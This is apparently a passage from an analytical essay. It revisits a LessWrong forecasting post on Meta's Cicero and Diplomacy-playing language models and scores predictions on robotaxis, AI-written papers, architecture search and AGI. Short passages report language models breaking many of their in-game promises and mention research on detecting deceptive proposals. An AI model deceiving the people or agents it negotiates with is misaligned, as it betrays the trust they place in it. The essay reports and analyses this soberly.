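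Koen Holtman, an AI safety researcher, made a related argument in the announcement thread. Cicero's designers had assembled several specialised programs by hand instead of enlarging a single one, so Holtman thought the result could just as easily support the view of Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of scaling, that researchers should combine neural networks with other methods.

Gwern replied that he, unlike Marcus, had predicted the result from scaling. In June 2020, writing about a program that played Diplomacy without messages, he had said that adding conversation could not be much harder, given the progress of language models. By his account, Cicero's makers and outside forecasters had expected in 2019 that this would take until 2029, but it took three years.

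That supports Gwern only weakly, because his 2020 comment gave no date. He also wrote that the main surprise about the timing was Meta's willingness to pay for the work, since Diplomacy is so niche that nobody had to solve it before 2030. If he is right, the early date reflects Meta's spending as well as the state of AI, and people who expected 2029 may have misjudged the spending.

Gwern also doubted that the hand-built parts were essential, and said the filters removed only 15.5% of messages. The rejection rate in Meta's live games was far higher, but Cicero did just as well against bots when it ran without its nonsense filters, which gives his broader point some support.

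Holtman answered that both theories could explain Cicero after the fact, and that neither had clearly won. This seems right about Cicero itself, but Gwern's theory also predicts that larger, simpler systems will overtake hand-built ones within a few years. Another commenter in the thread expected somebody to manage without Cicero's special parts "in the next year or two". Jeff Rose and Eli Tyre disagreed over whether one more surprise from existing methods is evidence about AGI. Their disagreement depends on the same issue, and Tyre's side looks stronger if general models can pick up Diplomacy without special training.

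### General language models at the board

It took slightly longer than that commenter expected. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and o1 on Diplomacy with and without negotiation. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, August 2025) was a fuller test. It used new software that describes the board in text and lets any language model play full-press games. The models had no training specific to Diplomacy.

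Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. Its score was the number of years it survived, up to 25, plus its supply centres at the end and a bonus for winning early. A player who lasted all 25 years and held 16 centres without winning would score 41. OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2 (±3.1), just ahead of the Chinese model Kimi K2 with 40.6 (±3.7). Google's small Gemma 3 came last of the twelve models in the published table, with 29.4.

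These scores show that general models can play the whole game, but not that they play it well. France was the best country in the Cicero experiments, and the opponents were small models that Duffy and colleagues chose partly to keep costs down. The game rejected between 6% and 14% of the tested models' orders as invalid. The software also helped the models by listing every legal order and working out the nearest enemies. Results also depended heavily on the instructions. When Duffy and colleagues told Devstral-Small to play aggressively, its wins as France rose from three games in ten to nine in ten.

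The results give little evidence about whether better models win by negotiating better. o3 beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points without messages but by only 0.65 points with them, a lead that could easily be due to chance. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it reluctant to take their territory.

They also used GPT-4o to judge whether four of the models kept their promises. On average, the models broke between 35% and 51% of them. These rates can't be compared directly with Cicero's 0.8%, which is a share of all messages, most of which contain no promise. A broken promise can also be a mistake rather than a betrayal. The models most often broke promises of support or joint attacks, and support orders are among the hardest for general models to write correctly.

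In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, an open general model, to play Diplomacy. They rewarded it mainly for gaining supply centres, at a cost of about $30,000. Its play improved in only one of the two training runs they analysed. Three experts on language models in Diplomacy took part, but only to rate explanations of the model's behaviour.

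Neither group measured its models against strong human players, and Duffy and colleagues list human opponents as future work. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) compares the tactics people and language models use, not who would win. Cicero's league result is therefore still better evidence of strength against people than anything in these studies. However, the models Duffy and colleagues tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, so current models could do at least as well as those scores.

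This evidence supports Gwern's side of the 2022 dispute about the direction of progress, since a general model can now plan, negotiate and finish a game without Cicero's specialised components. It also gives Tyre's argument some support, because these models acquired the ability as a by-product of general training. But even small models can now play passably, so the models' success may be partly due to passable Diplomacy being easier than it seemed.

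### What later systems took from Cicero

Cicero's planning method has lasted better than its overall design. *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used a version of that method, piKL, which balances expected gains against human habits, to train a language model to choose moves. An older program played games, piKL estimated the value of its possible orders, and the language model learned from those estimates. The model chose orders one unit at a time because a full turn can have more than 10^64 possible combinations.

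DipLLM outperformed Cicero in games without messages, so it beat Cicero's planner but did not test its negotiation. Xu and colleagues estimated, from the number of processors Meta had used, that DipLLM needed only 1.5% of Cicero's training data. The result doesn't clearly support either side of the scaling dispute, because a general language model played the games but had learned from a specialised planning method.

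*Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses another part of Cicero, the model that estimates what players stand to gain, to detect proposals that are likely to be deceptive.

Noam Brown, one of Cicero's lead researchers, joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on o1, the company's first model trained to reason at length before answering. Cicero and o1 both use extra computing power to work through a decision before making it. AlphaGo and Brown's earlier poker programs did the same, so the similarity is weak evidence that o1 drew on Cicero in particular.

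## Scoring the forecasts

Lao Mein ended his post with three numbered predictions and gave a fourth, for AGI, in the text. Each has a probability and a year, so readers can grade it with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it comes true and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it fails. Lower scores are better, and somebody who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

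| Forecast | Probability | Cost if true | Cost if false | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cabs cover 80% of most first-tier Chinese cities, and he meets one weekly | 80% by 2026 | 0.04 | 0.64 | False |
| AI writes at least half of a paper he publishes | 80% by 2025 | 0.04 | 0.64 | Unresolved |
| AI search finds a paradigm as valuable as the transformer | 30% by 2030 | 0.49 | 0.09 | Open |
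| AGI | 50% by 2030 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Open |

"By 2026" can mean before the year begins or before it ends, and he doesn't say which he meant.

### Driverless cabs

The first-tier cities are Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen, so "most" means at least three of them. "80%+ coverage" most naturally means that a passenger could call a driverless cab in at least 80% of the city.

He was right that the services would exist. By November 2025, the Chinese company Pony AI had licences for fully driverless service in all four cities, and S&P Global (2025) described it as the only company that did. But the service areas are much smaller than he expected. In Guangzhou, Pony AI has joined two zones into one of more than 1,000 square kilometres, according to its third-quarter results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). That is around 14% of the municipality's 7,400 or so square kilometres, but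 a higher share of the built-up city, because much of the municipality is hills and farmland.

Shenzhen is his best case. Particle News reported in late 2025 that Pony AI had a permit to operate cabs across nearly 2,000 square kilometres, practically the whole city. However, the company may serve a much smaller area than the permit allows.

If Beijing and Shanghai both fall short, the other two cities can't make up "most". Global Times' *Chinese companies gear up to shape a global ecosystem* (2026) describes driverless rides as commonplace within a demonstration zone in Beijing, and gives an example from Yizhuang, on the city's south-eastern edge. The zone has more than 1,500 vehicles, but these include delivery vans, street sweepers and patrol vehicles. In Shanghai, Pony AI has added its newly licensed cars to a service in Pudong, which makes up about a fifth of the municipality, but it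 doesn't yet cover all of Pudong. Shanghai's government announced only in August 2026 that it planned to deploy the technology at scale.

The companies have expanded into new cities faster than they have extended service within existing ones. 杨 (2026) reported in *百度Q3财报* that Baidu's service, Apollo Go, had reached 30 cities by October. Another rival, WeRide, had just over 1,800 vehicles in 13 countries at the end of July, according to Huxiu's *小马智行* (2026). This is partly because each car needs enough orders to break even. Pony AI's newest cars did so in Guangzhou at about 23 orders a day, so a company has good reason to look for busy districts before it serves quiet ones.

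Regulators also slowed the industry. On 31 March 2026, around 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go cabs stopped on the streets of Wuhan, stranding some passengers in fast traffic. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reported that China then suspended new licences and stopped companies from adding cars to their fleets. It was at least the second such pause after an incident involving Baidu, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). The forecast would have missed even without the freeze, because the gap was already far too large to close in eight months.

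The forecast therefore fails on either reading of the date. Pony AI had only 961 cabs in late 2025. It had 2,768 by the end of September 2026, but even if all of them worked in its Guangzhou zone, there would be fewer than three per square kilometre. The forecast also said Lao Mein would meet a driverless cab at least once a week. Only he knows whether he did, but both parts had to be true for the forecast to succeed. His penalty is 0.64.

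### A paper written by AI

Lao Mein's second forecast was that AI would write at least half the words of one of his published papers. It applied only if he kept working in "academic-adjacent fields", which was soon in doubt. Two days after the post, he asked the forum how to start a programming career in the West. By April 2025, he said on his profile that he was doing "solo work" on tokenizers, the programs that split text into pieces for a language model, and was open to job offers. He still listed bioinformatics as a speciality.

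None of the posts on that profile, the latest from September 2024, has a title about an AI-written paper. That is weak evidence that the forecast failed, because he had no particular reason to announce one. He also writes under a pseudonym, so readers can't look up his publications, and the forecast has to stay unresolved. If it did come true, his average score over the first two forecasts would be 0.34, still worse than the 0.25 he would have scored by saying 50% to both.

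### A successor to the transformer

Lao Mein gave a 30% chance that AI search would discover something that improves performance as much as the transformer, the design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that nearly all current language models use. He thought AI research had involved a good deal of trial and error, and that machines could surely take over testing experimental designs.

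*AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* made the boldest claim of this kind in 2025. It reports that a system called ASI-Arch proposed new designs, wrote the code and tested them without human help. After 1,773 experiments and 20,000 hours of processor time, the system had produced 106 designs that the paper describes as state of the art. All of them use linear attention, in which the work of relating the words in a text to each other grows in proportion to the text's length, rather than with the square of the length as in a standard transformer.

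ASI-Arch meets the requirement that AI carry out the search, but its results are much too small to count. They are variants within a family of designs that people had already invented. The experiments used about 11 processor-hours each on average, which is far too little to show that a design works in a large model. A LessWrong commenter suspected that the winning designs won by luck, which is possible. If a design with no real advantage had a 6% chance of beating the best existing scores by luck, 1,773 experiments would produce about 106 false winners.

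AI made much deeper discoveries in 2026. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4* (2026) describes a proof, generated by OpenAI's AI, that multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations. The best earlier method took about n^2.37. This result doesn't clearly match the discovery Lao Mein had in mind. Neural networks spend most of their computing time on matrix multiplication, but the exponent describes how the work grows as matrices become enormous, and a method with a better exponent can still be slower at the sizes that networks use. The result is also a faster way to do an existing operation rather than a new kind of AI.

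A qualifying discovery could already exist without outsiders knowing. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in what models can do. Those gains could come from many small improvements, and companies rarely publish their best methods. Recognition also takes time, so a design that an AI finds in 2029 might not prove valuable until well after the deadline.

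### AGI by 2030

In a comment on the post, WilliamKiely asked how Lao Mein could give AGI a 50% chance by 2030 but the new paradigm only 30%. He suggested that if AGI can do everything human researchers do, it should be able to find the next transformer.

Lao Mein replied that he was using "a weird definition", basically "an AI that can do my job". He imagined a set of transformers that together automate everything he does, and so replace most jobs in coding, research and advertising. He thought such systems would help with AI research but would not increase its output more than tenfold. He thanked WilliamKiely for pointing out the contradiction and said he needed to clarify many of his statements.

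With that definition, the two numbers are consistent as long as the chance of finding a new paradigm, given that AGI arrives by 2030, is no more than 60% (0.30 ÷ 0.50). That is reasonable, since AGI might arrive in 2029 and have little time to find one. A separate problem with the definition is that doing one bioinformatician's job is a very different threshold from replacing most information jobs, and could come years earlier.

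By late 2026, AI could do large parts of such jobs. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes moving about 535,000 lines of a programming tool's code into another language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude. In November, the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a solution to a decades-old problem about the cheapest way to connect a network. They wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", while they verified and simplified the work. In both cases people chose the task and took responsibility for the result, so neither shows AI doing a whole job.

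Prominent forecasts now put AGI before Lao Mein's date. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, expected it within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *It's Soon* (October 2026). He means a system with the full range of human mental abilities, which is a higher bar than Lao Mein's. His co-founder Shane Legg gave a 65% chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028, as Digg reported in November. Both work for a company that sells AI, and their forecasts could be wrong. Still, Lao Mein's date now looks much more sensible than the median answers in the survey Yudkowsky cited, which were decades later than 2030.

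His Brier score will never reflect this, because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens. The useful comparison will be with the scores of people who gave other probabilities for the same event.

### More papers and faster science

Lao Mein made two further predictions without probabilities. He expected "an explosion of low-impact papers in the next few years, especially from China" and a significant increase in scientific productivity within five years, much of it due to AI.

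He based both on a cynical account of how the median paper gets written. An academic who needs to publish looks for the most impressive paper their money and contacts allow, and other people's data are tempting because they are cheap. They try several hypotheses and keep the one with the lowest p-value, which is the probability of a result at least that strong if there were no real effect. They write up the result as an abstract and then a full paper. A middling journal sends it back a few times and accepts it once the author has added the recommended citations. Lao Mein thought that AI could already do or help with most of these steps, including searching public datasets, writing grant applications and making the changes a journal asks for.

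As he points out, nobody in this account corrects for the number of hypotheses tested. A researcher who tests 20 false hypotheses and accepts any p-value below 0.05 has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of making at least one false discovery.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the forecasting group AI Futures Project, replied that the median paper contributes "approximately 0 to scientific progress", so automating such papers would hardly speed anything up. He thought the bad news was that important research would accelerate too, and that each acceleration would contribute to the next.

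Lao Mein defended ordinary papers with an example from his work on cancer tests. Some mutations that build up in white blood cells with age, without causing disease, were interfering with his team's results. The team wanted to know how much these mutations arose because certain places in the genome mutate more easily. Before starting a long analysis, he found several twin studies in which identical twins were no more alike in these mutations than fraternal twins. He took this to mean that such places mattered little, and estimated that the papers had saved about a hundred hours of work. The example shows that simple papers can be useful, but also that someone has to find the useful ones, which gets harder as the number of papers grows.

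The commenter delton137 thought Lao Mein had made research sound too easy. He wrote that even a low-value paper usually takes a trained graduate student about a year, and that much of science depends on observation or theory rather than existing data.

The explosion came in almost the form Lao Mein described. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles* (*PLOS Biology*, 2025), Suchak and colleagues searched for papers that used NHANES, a large public survey of Americans' health, to link one factor to one disease. They found about four a year from 2014 to 2021 and 190 in the first nine months or so of 2024. From 2021 on, 292 of the 316 papers had a lead author based in China, compared with 2 of 25 before that. When the researchers corrected 28 reported links with depression for multiple testing, fewer than half remained statistically significant.

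The study can't show how much of this was due to AI. The count had already risen to 33 in 2022, and ChatGPT wasn't released until the end of that November, so public data and pressure to publish must have started the rise. Lao Mein also expected the papers to have "even worse English than normal", a prediction that has held up poorly because language models write fluent English.

The rise in submissions has since reached other fields. The preprint server arXiv, which mostly hosts physics, mathematics and computer science, limited each submitter to two papers a month in October 2026. It explained in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363, and that its moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Despite the cap, submissions rose again that month to 42,152, according to Times Higher Education. Some of the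 extra papers are surely good, so the total alone doesn't show that quality has fallen.

The productivity forecast runs until November 2027 and looks likely to come true, though the evidence is uneven. In *AI in Science* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, about a sixth of a 40-hour week. But people are poor judges of their own time savings, and saving time doesn't necessarily lead to more discoveries. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that faster work at one stage moves the bottleneck to later ones, such as testing.

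That limits Lao Mein's claim that, because scientists can throw away the bad ideas, "quantity is quality" in research. Scientists first have to find out which ideas are bad, which in most sciences takes experiments. Mathematics and theoretical computer science have moved faster, partly because a computer can check many of the results. Kokotajlo was therefore right about both kinds of research: mass-produced papers have added little, and AI has sped up some of the work that matters.

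### Yudkowsky's forecast

Yudkowsky gave no probability for his 2017 forecast that AGI would have no fire alarm, but he ended it with the word "Period".

The events of 2026 test this better than any earlier ones. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and Hassabis, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him. In November, Amodei proposed a law that could make labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

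This goes well beyond what Yudkowsky thought likely. He expected the heads of major AI groups to keep writing articles against alarm until the end. He also predicted that any general panic would come from something like a Hollywood film and focus on minor dangers. These warnings come from people who build the systems, and they concern AI that improves AI. An employee of a leading lab can now say, without looking foolish, that AGI may be close, which is much of what an alarm was supposed to achieve.

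But there is still no common knowledge. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. Somebody could share this objection to the plan and its motives while believing that AGI is near. The disagreement still counts in Yudkowsky's favour, because his alarm required people to agree on what to do as well as on the danger. Amodei opposes a general pause.

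Yudkowsky also imagined what sceptics would say shortly before AGI, including that no AI was writing computer science papers. AI now supplies the main ideas for some computer science papers, and people still argue about AGI, much as he expected.

His forecast has held so far, but it was a fairly safe one. Few political questions produce a sign that "everyone knows and agrees on", so much useful action could happen without proving him wrong. The calls of 2026 also built up over months, and no single event clearly triggered them, which is closer to Grace's account of concern that spreads step by step.
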